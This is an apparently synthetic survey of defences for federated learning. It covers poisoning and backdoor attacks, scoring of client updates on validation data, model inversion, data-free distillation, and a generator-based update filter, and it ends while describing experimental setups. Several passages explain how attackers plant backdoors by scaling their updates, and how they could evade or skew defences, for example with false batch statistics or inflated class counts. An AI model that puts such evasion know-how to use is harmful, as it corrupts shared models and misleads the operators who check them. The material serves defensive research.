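# Reconstructing validation data from a federated global model by inversion or data-free distillation

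## Why would a server rebuild validation data from its own model?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave the devices or organisations that hold them. A central server sends a shared global model to participants called clients. Each client trains it further on private data and returns the updated model, and the server combines the results. Google has used this method to predict the next word on phone keyboards, and a group of pharmaceutical companies has used it for drug discovery. Because the server receives only the models, not the data, it cannot directly check whether a client trained honestly. One defence is to test every returned model on a small labelled validation set. The server usually has no such set, so several recent methods try to compute one from the global model.

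### One round of training

The standard procedure, federated averaging or FedAvg, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In round $t$ the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Each selected client $k$ makes one or more passes of gradient descent over its own $n_k$ examples and sends back new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. The server averages these, weighting each client by the size of its dataset:

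$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples. A client can send the difference $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ instead of $w_{t+1}^k$ with the same result, and "client update" means either one.

Privacy and volume are the obvious reasons for leaving the data where they are. McMahan and colleagues add that the data on people's phones differ from anything a server could easily collect, and this reason matters more for validation. People write chat messages differently from Wikipedia articles, and their phone photos look unlike typical pictures on Flickr.

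Clients' data also differ. If every client held a random draw from the common pool (the IID case), each one's loss would on average equal the global loss. Non-IID data break that assumption, and experimenters usually simulate them with a Dirichlet distribution. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew each client's class proportions from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the overall class mix. A very large $\alpha$ gives every client the overall mix, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero each client holds a single class. They split CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, over 100 clients. Plain FedAvg reached only 30.1% accuracy in the most skewed settings, against 86.0% for centralised training. The value of $\alpha$ is a better guide to skew than labels such as "severe", which papers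 use loosely. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) treats 0.5 as severe, while Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, call 1 moderate and reserve "extreme" for 0.1.

Non-IID data makes a defender's job harder because even honest clients' updates differ from one another. An odd-looking update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data.

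### Poisoning

A malicious client can tamper with its training data or put arbitrary parameters in its update. Attackers do this with two different aims.

An untargeted attack is meant to make the global model err on all kinds of inputs. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes malicious updates computed to push the global model as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise have moved. The server under attack used Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack raised the error rate from 0.11 to 0.75.

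After a backdoor attack, the global model keeps its accuracy on ordinary inputs but assigns inputs that carry a chosen pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker has picked. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, give the example of an image classifier that labels all cars with a racing stripe as birds. In their experiments, a single attacker selected in a single round brought the global model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. The server averages the clients' updates, so if a hundred clients have equal weight, each update counts for a hundredth of the result. The attacker multiplies its update by a hundred to compensate, and so replaces the global model with its own. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers this one-shot replacement less realistic than an attack in which malicious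 clients submit backdoored updates over many rounds.

Two quantities keep the aims apart. For a global model $G$, a trigger function $T$ and the attacker's class $y'$, Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FLShield*, define them in essentially this form:

$$\text{main accuracy} = \Pr[G(x)=y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[G(T(x))=y' \mid y \neq y']$$

An untargeted attacker wants to lower the model's accuracy on clean data. A backdoor attacker wants to raise the attack success rate without changing that accuracy, so a test on clean data can miss the backdoor. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports an example on non-IID MNIST. Under plain averaging, the backdoor attack reached a success rate of 1.00. The error on normal digits was 0.02, compared with 0.04 without any attack, so a test on clean digits would have ranked the backdoored model higher.

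### Scoring updates

Many defences use no data. They compare the updates with each other and discard or dampen the outliers, for instance by taking the median of each parameter. These rules need an honest majority, and they work less well when honest updates vary widely. With update scoring, the server instead tests each submitted model on a validation set and uses the result to accept, reject or weight it.

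Fang and colleagues tried this by computing the new global model twice for each client, once with that client's model included ($A$) and once without it ($B$). The difference in validation error, $E_A - E_B$, measures how much harm the client does. A second version uses the difference in loss, $L_A - L_B$, which also reflects how confident the model was in each answer. The server then drops the $c$ clients with the largest values, where $c$ is an assumed upper limit on the number of attackers.

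With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a validation set of 100 MNIST images, rejection had mixed results. When the server used a trimmed mean (averaging after cutting off the extremes), an attack built for that rule raised the error from 0.12 to 0.23, and loss-based rejection brought it back to 0.12. Against the attack on Krum, loss-based rejection only lowered the error from 0.72 to 0.58. When the server used the median, rejection by error rate raised the error from 0.19 to 0.25. Fang and colleagues attribute such failures to the removal of honest models. Loss did as well as error rate or better in most of the comparisons, perhaps because an error rate on 100 images can only change in steps of 0.01. These tests used real, clean validation images, so there is no reason to expect perfect scoring from reconstructed ones.

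FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, uses the data differently. The server keeps a small clean "root dataset", 100 examples by default, and in every round trains the global model on it just as a client would. This produces a reference update $g_0$. Each client update $g_i$ then receives a trust score, the cosine of its angle with the reference, with negative values set to zero:

$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right)$$

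The server rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes the average weighted by trust:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

Three updates with cosines of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5 would get weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Across six datasets with 20% malicious clients, untargeted attacks left the error at most 0.04 above that of FedAvg without an attack, and the backdoor success rate never passed 0.03. The backdoor result is limited, though, because the only backdoor attack tested multiplies its updates, which rescaling is well suited to counter. When Cao and colleagues turned rescaling off, the same attack raised the error on MNIST to 0.94. A slow backdoor with updates of normal size would be a harder test.

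FLTrust also depends on what its root dataset contains. Cao and colleagues tested it with root datasets skewed towards one class. On non-IID MNIST, with 40% of the examples from one class, the error under attack stayed at or below 0.08. With 80%, an attack designed against FLTrust raised the error to 0.90. On CIFAR-10, the 80% skew ruined training even without an attack. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may fail if someone has poisoned the root dataset.

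### Where would the data come from?

Researchers disagree about whether a server can get such a set. Cao and colleagues think it often can, because a company can pay people to label a hundred digits or ask its own employees to type on the keyboard. This seems right for digits. It is less convincing for medical records or private messages, and a set made by staff must still resemble what the clients hold. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues object in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* that the server can hardly know the distribution of the clients' data, and that holding validation data could itself infringe on privacy.

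The clients do have suitable data, so the server could ask them to do the testing. In *FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024), randomly chosen clients rank the updates by loss on their own examples, and the server combines the rankings by majority vote because malicious reviewers can lie. Reviewers also see other clients' models, from which they might reconstruct private training data. FLShield, by Kabir and colleagues, therefore shows its validators only blends of several updates.

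The remaining option is to compute validation inputs from the global model, which the server already has. That model was trained on client data, so the inputs might stand in for that data. Zafar and colleagues train a generator network to produce inputs that the current global model assigns to a requested class. The server then scores the client updates on those inputs, which requires no outside data and no extra work from the clients.

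Samples computed from the global model and random noise can hold no more information about the clients' data than the global model does. This follows from the data processing inequality, which McMahan and colleagues apply to model updates, pointing out that an update can never contain more information than the raw data behind it. The samples are useful to the server because they convert the model's parameters into inputs with expected outputs, which it can use to test any submitted model.

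### What the server can invert

The current global model is the simplest starting point. The server always has it, and it combines the contributions of many clients. However, it is a single snapshot, and it retains any poisoning that got through in earlier rounds.

The sequence of global models contains more information than a single model because it records how the parameters changed as well as their final values. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeFL, a method that builds a synthetic dataset from the global models of the first rounds and uses it to judge later updates.

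A server could also invert a single client's update. The reconstructed samples would then describe only that client, which would help the server detect a dishonest client but threaten the privacy of honest ones. Kabir and colleagues treat reconstructing training data from individual updates as a privacy attack, but FedInv, a method that *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) cites, uses such inversion as the basis of a defence.

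Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot invert individual ones. It could still invert the global model, but it would have no individual models to score. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that secure aggregation helps attackers in general, because the server can neither detect an abnormal update nor trace it to its sender. Any defence that scores updates therefore requires clients to give up part of the protection that secure aggregation gives them.

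### Three demands on the samples

Reconstructed samples can be judged by whether they resemble client data, whether a student model trained on them learns the task, or whether updates scored on them rank correctly, with honest ones above malicious ones. Update scoring requires the last of these. Samples can meet one of these criteria and still fail another.

Validation data can resemble real data and still rank model updates poorly. When Cao and colleagues filled FLTrust's root dataset entirely with examples of one class, every image was a genuine MNIST digit, yet the error was 0.80 even without an attack. Resemblance may not be necessary either. Zafar and colleagues use their samples to filter updates while accepting that they "may not resemble raw inputs", and Dou and colleagues require only that malicious and honest models perform differently on the synthetic set.

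Training on the rebuilt data is a different use from scoring with it. *DYNAFED* (2022) derives pseudo-data from the early sequence of global models and fine-tunes the global model on them, which makes training on non-IID data faster and steadier. It compares this with FedGen, which trains a generator with the help of the global model. FedGen brought only a slight improvement, late in training, because its generator depends on the quality of the global model. But data that trains a model poorly may still be good enough for scoring. Cao and colleagues trained a model on the 100 root examples alone and got an error of 0.21 on MNIST, but when they used the same examples to weight client updates, the global model's error was 0.05. Conversely, clean, varied images can train a student model very well but miss a backdoor, since a backdoored model can get a perfect score on images that don't contain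 the trigger.

Realistic images or a well-trained student model are weak evidence that a reconstructed validation set will protect a federation. That depends on whether poisoning already in the global model taints the samples, and on how accurately scores on those samples separate malicious updates from honest ones, especially when honest clients hold very different data. It also depends on how much the samples reveal about the people whose private data trained the model.

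## How are samples recovered from a trained network?

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels. Model inversion instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. To get a picture of a cat from an image classifier, one starts with an image of random pixels and computes the loss, which measures how far the classifier's output is from the label "cat". The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows how to change each one to reduce the loss. After a couple of thousand small steps, the classifier labels the image "cat" with near certainty. A federated server can do this alone because the method requires only the weights.

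The resulting image usually still looks like noise. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, inverted classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 in this way and then used the images for distillation: they trained a new network, the student, to copy the original network's outputs on them. The student reached between 13% and 14% accuracy on real images, where guessing gives 10%. Inversion methods therefore add a prior, a second term that penalises inputs unlike real data. For a classifier $f$ and a chosen label $y$, the search becomes

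$$\min_{x}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \mathcal{R}(x)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the label loss and $\mathcal{R}$ is the prior. The methods differ mostly in what they put into $\mathcal{R}$.

### What the label loss leaves out

A classifier with two input features is enough to show why the prior matters so much. Let its weights be $(2, 0)$, so that it gives class 1 the probability $\sigma(2x_1 + 0 \cdot x_2)$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose that in the training data the second feature averages 5 in both classes, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. The loss for the label "class 1" and its gradient are

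$$\mathcal{L} = \log(1 + e^{-2x_1}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1} = -2\,(1 - \sigma(2x_1)), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2} = 0$$

The search starts at $(0, 0.3)$, where the probability is 0.5. One step of size 1 moves $x_1$ to 1 and raises the probability to 0.88. At $x_1 = 5$ the probability is 0.99995, but the loss is still above zero, so the gradient keeps increasing $x_1$ without limit. The second feature stays at 0.3 throughout. A penalty on large inputs, such as $0.1\,\|x\|^2$, stops the first feature at about 1.06, but it also shrinks the second to 0, even further from 5.

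The classifier's weights do not determine its training data, so a better search algorithm would not help. A dataset whose second feature averaged −100 could have produced the same weights. Deep networks have the same problem on a larger scale. *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2021) calls inversion ill-conditioned because many different inputs satisfy its criteria, and *Beyond Statistical Priors* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes the search as "severely underdetermined".

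Because of this gap, a server can miss a harmful update. Suppose a client returns the weights $(2, 3)$. The old model correctly gave a real example of the other class, at $(-2, 5)$, a score of −4, but the new model gives it −4 + 15 = 11 and misclassifies it. On inverted samples whose second feature is 0, the two models give identical scores, so a server that validated on those samples would accept the update.

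If the model had also stored the average of each feature, the server could penalize batches whose second feature did not average 5. Many image classifiers store similar statistics.

### DeepInversion

Batch normalisation is a common layer in image networks. During training, it rescales each internal feature using that feature's mean and variance over the current batch. It also keeps running averages of both for use as fixed values after training. These averages remain in the finished model and summarise the training data at every depth of the network.

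DeepInversion, the method of Yin and colleagues, uses them as a prior. It optimises a batch of images $\hat{x}$ with

$$\mathcal{R}(\hat{x}) = \alpha_{\text{tv}} \mathcal{R}_{\text{TV}}(\hat{x}) + \alpha_{\ell_2} \|\hat{x}\|_2 + \alpha_{\text{f}} \sum_{l} \Big( \|m_l - \bar{m}_l\|_2 + \|v_l - \bar{v}_l\|_2 \Big)$$

The first two terms form the image prior. Total variation, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{TV}}$, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and the $\ell_2$ term penalises extreme pixel values. In the sum, $m_l$ and $v_l$ are the means and variances that the synthetic batch produces at layer $l$, and the barred symbols are the stored values. The $\alpha$ factors weight each term.

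Most of the gain in accuracy came from matching the stored statistics. With a ResNet-34 network as the teacher (the model to copy) and the smaller ResNet-18 as the student, the label loss alone gave the student 13.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding the image prior raised this to 30.0%, and matching the statistics raised it to 91.4%, compared with 95.4% for the teacher. Yin and colleagues added a further term, which favours images on which the teacher and the current student disagree, because plain inversion tends to repeat the same few kinds of image. This brought the student to 93.3%.

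In an experiment more relevant to update scoring, they inverted a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested other ImageNet classifiers on the resulting images. With only the image prior, ResNet-50 classified all of its own images correctly, but ResNet-18 classified only 28.0% correctly and VGG-11, an older design, 6.7%. Adding the statistics term raised ResNet-18's accuracy to 94.4% and VGG-11's to 80.1%. A validation set has to work on models other than the one it came from, and images that depend on the quirks of a single network would give honest clients low scores too. However, client updates start from the global model, so they should resemble it far more than VGG-11 resembles ResNet-50.

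Compute time is a problem for distillation but much less so for validation. Yin and colleagues needed 2,800 GPU-hours to make 215,000 ImageNet-sized images. A faster version, which starts at low resolution, made 84 images in six minutes on one GPU. At that rate, a validation set of 100 images would take about seven minutes.

### Batch-normalisation statistics in a federation

These statistics describe the training data well when one machine has processed all of it. In federated training, each client computes them on its own examples, and the server usually averages what the clients send. *Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning* (Guerraoui, Pinot and colleagues, 2024) shows that averaging gives the right overall mean but the wrong variance, because it leaves out the differences between the clients' means.

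Suppose two clients are of equal size, and a feature has mean 0 at one and mean 10 at the other, with variance 1 at both. The server stores a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, but the variance of the pooled data is 26, which is the average variance of 1 plus 25 for the spread of the two means. DeepInversion would then search for images on which this feature is close to 5, a value that hardly any real example has.

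This gets worse as the clients' data differ more. *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning* (2019) found that feature means computed on batches from different data partitions diverged by 1% to 5% when the data were IID and by 6% to 61% when they were not. Such differences also harm the model itself. In an example from Guerraoui and colleagues, ten clients each hold a single class. Each client subtracts its own mean, so all ten classes end up at the same point and the next layer can no longer separate them.

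Federated BatchNorm has clients normalise with shared statistics from earlier rounds, and the server adds the between-client variance that averaging the clients' own variances leaves out. It matched centralised training on CIFAR-10. To limit the damage from clients that send false statistics, the server can use a median or trimmed mean instead of an average. False statistics also matter to a defender who relies on DeepInversion, because a malicious client could use them to shift the target that the server's images must match.

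Other federations avoid batch normalisation altogether. Group normalisation and layer normalisation compute their means and variances from one example at a time and keep no running averages, so the third term of DeepInversion's prior has no stored statistics to match. Vision transformers and other recent designs also lack these statistics. He and colleagues found that existing data-free methods lose much of their accuracy on such teachers.

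He and colleagues also examined why matching batch normalisation statistics helps. Matching only those of the deepest block gave nearly the same student accuracy as matching all of them, while matching those of the shallow blocks barely helped. Deep layers respond to the kind of object in an image and shallow ones to texture, so they conclude that the statistics help by providing information about the classes. Their method, UniDFKD, gets this information from a language model instead. The model writes varied descriptions of each class, and a text encoder turns these into inputs for an image generator. A further term favours images whose decisive features lie near the centre, as they do in most photographs. Averaged over their tests, student accuracy was 17 points higher than that of NAYER, the strongest earlier method, when teacher and student shared a type of architecture, and 24 points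 higher when they did not. UniDFKD removes the dependence on batch normalisation, but its samples come partly from the language model's descriptions and not only from the federation's data. That is probably harmless for classes such as cats and lorries, but would be harder to justify for a hospital's internal diagnostic codes.

### Training a generator to find disagreements

Data-free distillation usually replaces the pixel-by-pixel search with a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, present one of the simplest versions, known as ZSKT. A fixed teacher $T$ and a student $S$ each give a probability for every class. The generator $G$ produces images on which the two disagree, and the student learns to agree with the teacher on those images:

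$$\min_{S}\ \max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)} \Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big( T(G(z)) \,\|\, S(G(z)) \big) \Big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(t \,\|\, s) = \sum_i t_i \log \frac{t_i}{s_i}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. With two classes, if the teacher gives 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19. Each iteration draws a batch of random vectors $z$, takes one gradient step on the generator to raise the divergence, and then takes ten steps on the student to lower it. As the student comes to match the teacher in one region of the input space, the generator has to produce samples from another. Micaelli and Storkey ran 80,000 iterations on CIFAR-10.

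This procedure uses no chosen label or prior. Micaelli and Storkey say they want images that are useful for training, whether or not they resemble the real data. After about a tenth of the run, most of the images are high-frequency patterns that mean nothing to a person. The teacher still assigns its top class an average probability of about 0.8, compared with about 0.3 for the student. The student nevertheless reached 83.7% accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images, against 91.0% for the same network trained on the real data. Evidently, a teacher's outputs on meaningless inputs can contain a lot of information. In a preliminary test on MNIST, a simple student reached 90% after learning to copy a teacher's outputs on random noise.

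Contrastive model inversion, or CMI, the method of Fang, Song and colleagues, combines this disagreement term with the two ingredients of DeepInversion:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{bn}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bn}}$ measures the mismatch with the stored statistics, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the label loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ falls as teacher and student disagree more. Nothing in this sum discourages near-copies, so CMI adds a term for variety. A small extra network maps each image to a vector. The contrastive loss is low when two views of the same image, such as the whole picture and a crop, have similar vectors while different images have dissimilar ones:

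$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cr}} = -\mathbb{E}_i \left[ \log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(x_i, x_i^+)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\text{sim}(x_i, x_j^-)/\tau)} \right]$$

Here $x_i^+$ is another view of image $x_i$, the $x_j^-$ are other images, sim is the cosine similarity of the vectors and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. CMI also compares each image with those from earlier batches, which it keeps in a memory bank. For each new batch, it trains a new generator from scratch and adds the resulting images to the bank. This suits a server that needs validation data, because CMI produces a stored, varied set of images, whereas ZSKT produces a trained student network.

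*Close Shortcut Wins Long* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CSWL, a method that addresses uneven image quality across classes. It begins from the same min-max objective, though the generator loss it lists has a label term, a batch-normalisation term and a new reconstruction term. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues noticed that midway through training, generators for CIFAR-10 produced fairly clear birds and frogs while other classes remained abstract noise. They attribute this to the teacher being more accurate on some classes than others, and to generators relying on a few frequency bands of the image. CSWL randomly rescales each frequency's strength and mixes these strengths between classes. It also removes the strongest tenth of the frequencies from an image and trains a decoder to restore them, which stabilises training.

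The server needs usable samples of every class to validate an update. If the samples labelled "cat" are noise, the server can't tell whether an update has made the model worse at recognizing cats, even if the samples labelled "bird" are good.

### How close do the students come?

Researchers usually measure success by the student's accuracy on real test images, which the table gives in per cent. Most of the figures are taken from Lyu and colleagues, and the CMI figure for Tiny-ImageNet is from Fang, Song and colleagues. On the first three datasets, the teacher is a ResNet-34 and the student is a ResNet-18. On ImageNet, both are ResNet-50. The DeepInversion figures for the two CIFAR datasets include its disagreement term. NAYER is an earlier generator method that takes text embeddings of the class labels as input.

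| Dataset (classes, image width in pixels) | Teacher | Student on real data | DeepInversion | ZSKT | CMI | NAYER | CSWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10, 32) | 95.70 | 95.20 | 93.26 | 93.32 | 94.84 | 95.21 | 95.52 |
| CIFAR-100 (100, 32) | 77.94 | 77.10 | 61.32 | 67.74 | 77.04 | 77.54 | 77.70 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200, 64) | 66.44 | 64.87 | – | – | 64.01 | 64.17 | 64.43 |
| ImageNet (1,000, 224) | 75.45 | 75.45 | 68.00 | – | – | 68.92 | 69.34 |

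On small images, data-free students have caught up with students trained on real data, and on both CIFAR datasets the best are slightly ahead. The comparison slightly favors the data-free students, because they had a stronger teacher to copy while the others learned from the labels alone. Micaelli and Storkey made a stricter comparison on photographs of house numbers, where both students had the teacher's help. The data-free student scored 94.1% and the one with real images scored 95.9%. Weaker students also lag further behind. When a much smaller network, WRN-16-1, learned CIFAR-100 from a WRN-40-2 teacher, CSWL reached 63.75%, against 65.31% with real data.

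A gap of six points remains on ImageNet, the largest dataset in these comparisons. Progress since 2019 looks modest, from 68.00% for DeepInversion to 69.34% for CSWL. The training schedule may matter more than the method, since Yin and colleagues got 73.8% from DeepInversion images by training for longer and blending pairs of images, with a teacher at 77.3%. Many methods are not tested on ImageNet. *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tests nothing larger than Tiny-ImageNet, and *CAE-DFKD* (2025) remarks that ImageNet results are rare because they require so much computation.

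A student can reach high accuracy by training on synthetic images that don't look real. Lyu and colleagues also report the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of synthetic and real images and is lower when they are more alike. With a VGG-11 teacher on CIFAR-10, NAYER had a distance of 318 and a student accuracy of 92.37%. CSWL without its reconstruction task had a worse distance (352) but higher student accuracy (92.48%). The full method improved both, to 288 and 92.70%, though a distance of 288 means the images are still very different from real photographs.

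All of these teachers were fully trained centrally on balanced data. A federated server's model is still in training, often on very uneven data, so the results in the table are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for the federated case.

### Generators on a federated server

Federated learning researchers first adopted data-free distillation to improve accuracy on non-IID data, with no thought of catching attackers. In FedGen, by Zhu, Hong and Zhou (2021), in *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, the server trains a generator and sends it to the clients. The generator does not make images. It takes a label $y$ and some noise and produces a vector $z$ of the kind that a network's last layer receives. The server trains it so that the last layers of the $K$ client models, with their outputs $g$ averaged, assign $z$ to $y$:

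$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{y}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim G_w(\cdot|y)} \left[ \ell\!\left( \sigma\!\left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} g(z; \theta_k^p) \right), y \right) \right]$$

Here $w$ are the generator's parameters, $\theta_k^p$ are the parameters of client $k$'s last layer, $\ell$ is the label loss and $\sigma$ now turns the averaged outputs into class probabilities. Each client then trains on these vectors alongside its own data, and so learns about classes it rarely sees. In a toy problem with three clients whose data did not overlap, this raised one client's accuracy from 81.2% to 98.4%.

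Zhu and colleagues chose feature vectors over images because they take less computation to generate and may leak less about users. When used to score updates, however, the vectors can test only the network's last layer, because that is where they enter. An attacker could tamper with all the earlier layers without affecting the score.

FedFTG, from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning Global Model via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Non-IID Federated Learning*, generates full inputs and keeps them on the server. After the usual averaging, the server fine-tunes the global model $\omega$ with the client models as teachers:

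$$\min_{\omega}\ \max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_{z, y} \big[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{md}} - \lambda_{\text{cls}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} - \lambda_{\text{dis}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} \big]$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{md}}$, is the divergence between the global model and the client models, so the generator is again trained to produce samples on which they disagree. The second term keeps the samples within what the client models classify as class $y$, and the third penalises samples that are too similar. For each class, a client's weight as a teacher is its share of that class's examples, which the server calculates from counts that the clients report. This is sensible if the clients are honest, but an attacker could report a huge count for one class and become almost the only teacher for it.

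On CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and a Dirichlet alpha of 0.3, FedFTG reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 79.6% for FedAvg, 79.7% for FedGen and 92.6% for centralised training. When Zhang and colleagues changed FedFTG's generator to produce features instead of inputs, accuracy fell by one to two percentage points. Each round of FedFTG took about twice as long as a round of FedAvg.

Both methods need models that already work reasonably well, which *DYNAFED* criticises. Their teachers are client models, which start each round from the global model and drift towards the classes their client holds. A generator can learn only what these models associate with a label such as "cat". If they classify many dogs as cats, an image of a dog satisfies the label loss as well as an image of a cat does, and training the generator for longer will not correct this. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a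 client model gives misleading information about classes it has hardly seen, so FedFTG generates fewer samples of rare classes.

On CIFAR-10 with an alpha of 0.01, *DYNAFED* reports 39.3% for plain averaging and 40.2% for FedGen, a difference well within the variation of either result. It does not report a figure for FedFTG, whose code was not public at the time. Zhang and colleagues treat an alpha of 0.2 as already extreme.

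A server that scores updates on such samples depends on the global model in the same way. When the global model is poor, the expected answers include its mistakes. An honest client whose training has corrected some of those mistakes can then score worse than a client that returns the global model unchanged.

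## How does a generator trained on the current global model filter updates?

Zafar and colleagues accept this dependence on the global model and propose a complete defence. In every round, their server trains a generator against the current global model, tests the clients' returned models on the generated images, and averages only those that score well.

### A GAN with no real images

The method adapts the conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks normally train against each other. The generator makes images from random noise and a class label, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing images. Training the discriminator requires real images, which the server does not have.

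Earlier GAN-based defences mostly avoided this problem by using real data. *Detecting and mitigating poisoning attacks in federated learning using generative adversarial networks* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) generates "auditing data" and removes clients whose models classify it poorly, but according to Zafar and colleagues the method relies on an outside dataset. *GAN-inspired Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning Systems* (Palanisamy Sundar, Li and colleagues) has some clients train backdoored models on request so that the server can learn to recognise them. The server checks those models on a small set of real examples from every class. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) avoids outside data by reconstructing clients' private examples. The server reconstructs 200 images from gradients in the first 20 rounds, and generative models start from these images to simulate client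 data.

Zafar and colleagues need no real images because they put the global model in the discriminator's place. They freeze its weights $w_t$ and train only the generator $G$, which takes noise $z$ and a requested label $y$:

$$\min_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z,\; y \sim p_y} \big[ \ell\big( f_{w_t}(G(z \mid y)),\, y \big) \big]$$

Here $f_{w_t}$ is the global model and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the requested label. Each training step draws noise and labels, generates images, runs them through the global model and adjusts the generator to lower the loss. After training, the server generates $q$ images for each of the $C$ classes and uses these $qC$ images, with the requested labels, as its validation set.

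This method is model inversion with the label loss and no prior, except that it trains a generator instead of optimizing each image pixel by pixel. Despite the name, it does not train two networks against each other. In the DeepInversion experiments, a student network learned almost nothing from images made with the label loss and no prior, but here the images only have to work on models that have just started training from the global model.

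### Where the samples fall

Zafar and colleagues say the samples concentrate near the model's decision boundaries, where its predicted class changes. Such samples would be very useful, because a harmful update that shifts a boundary changes the predictions near it first.

The loss pushes samples away from class boundaries and has no term that pulls them closer. On a boundary between two classes, the model gives each a probability of at most 0.5, so the loss is at least 0.69. Well inside a class, where the probability is 0.99, the loss is 0.01.

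Suppose the global model has one input feature $x$ and gives class 1 the probability $\sigma(x)$, so the decision boundary is at 0. A malicious update moves the boundary to 1. The updated model assigns a class 1 sample at 0.5 to class 0, which exposes the change. It still assigns a sample at 4 to class 1, and the loss on that sample rises only from 0.018 to 0.049. The generator's loss is lower for the sample at 4 than for the one at 0.5.

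Some samples may still end up near a boundary, because training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Zafar and colleagues illustrate their description with a two-dimensional toy problem in which the synthetic points spread across the whole plane. However, for clarity they removed points that were too close to others, which hides any clumps. Adding a loss term that penalises a large gap between the two highest class probabilities would produce boundary samples more dependably.

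The loss also does not encourage variety. A generator could reach the same minimum by ignoring the noise and returning one confidently classified image per class. For a ten-class problem, the server would then have only ten distinct test images, however many it generated. CMI and FedFTG both include terms to prevent this.

The samples therefore mostly test whether an update still recognises inputs that the global model classifies confidently. That should catch an update that badly damages the model, but it could miss a small shift in one decision boundary.

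### From scores to decisions

The server computes each returned model's accuracy or loss on the synthetic set, reversing the sign of the loss so that a higher score is always better. Zafar and colleagues try three rules for choosing which updates to keep:

- The fixed threshold accepts every update that scores above a constant.
- The adaptive threshold accepts every update that scores above the mean of the current round.
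- The clustered filter splits the scores into two groups with the k-means algorithm and accepts the group that contains the best score.

Suppose seven honest updates have accuracies of 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85, and three malicious ones have 0.10. The mean is 0.67, so the adaptive threshold accepts all the honest updates and rejects all the malicious ones. If only the seven honest clients take part, the mean is 0.91, and the server rejects three of their updates. The clustered filter has the same weakness, because k-means finds two groups whether or not any client is malicious.

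So the two relative rules work best when some updates are very bad, but they discard honest updates when none are. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but someone has to choose its value.

### Results when clients hold similar data

Zafar and colleagues simulated 100 clients, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were malicious. The server drew ten clients at random in each of 200 rounds, and the honest ones trained for ten passes over their own data. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The Dirichlet alpha was 100, 10, 1 or 0.1.

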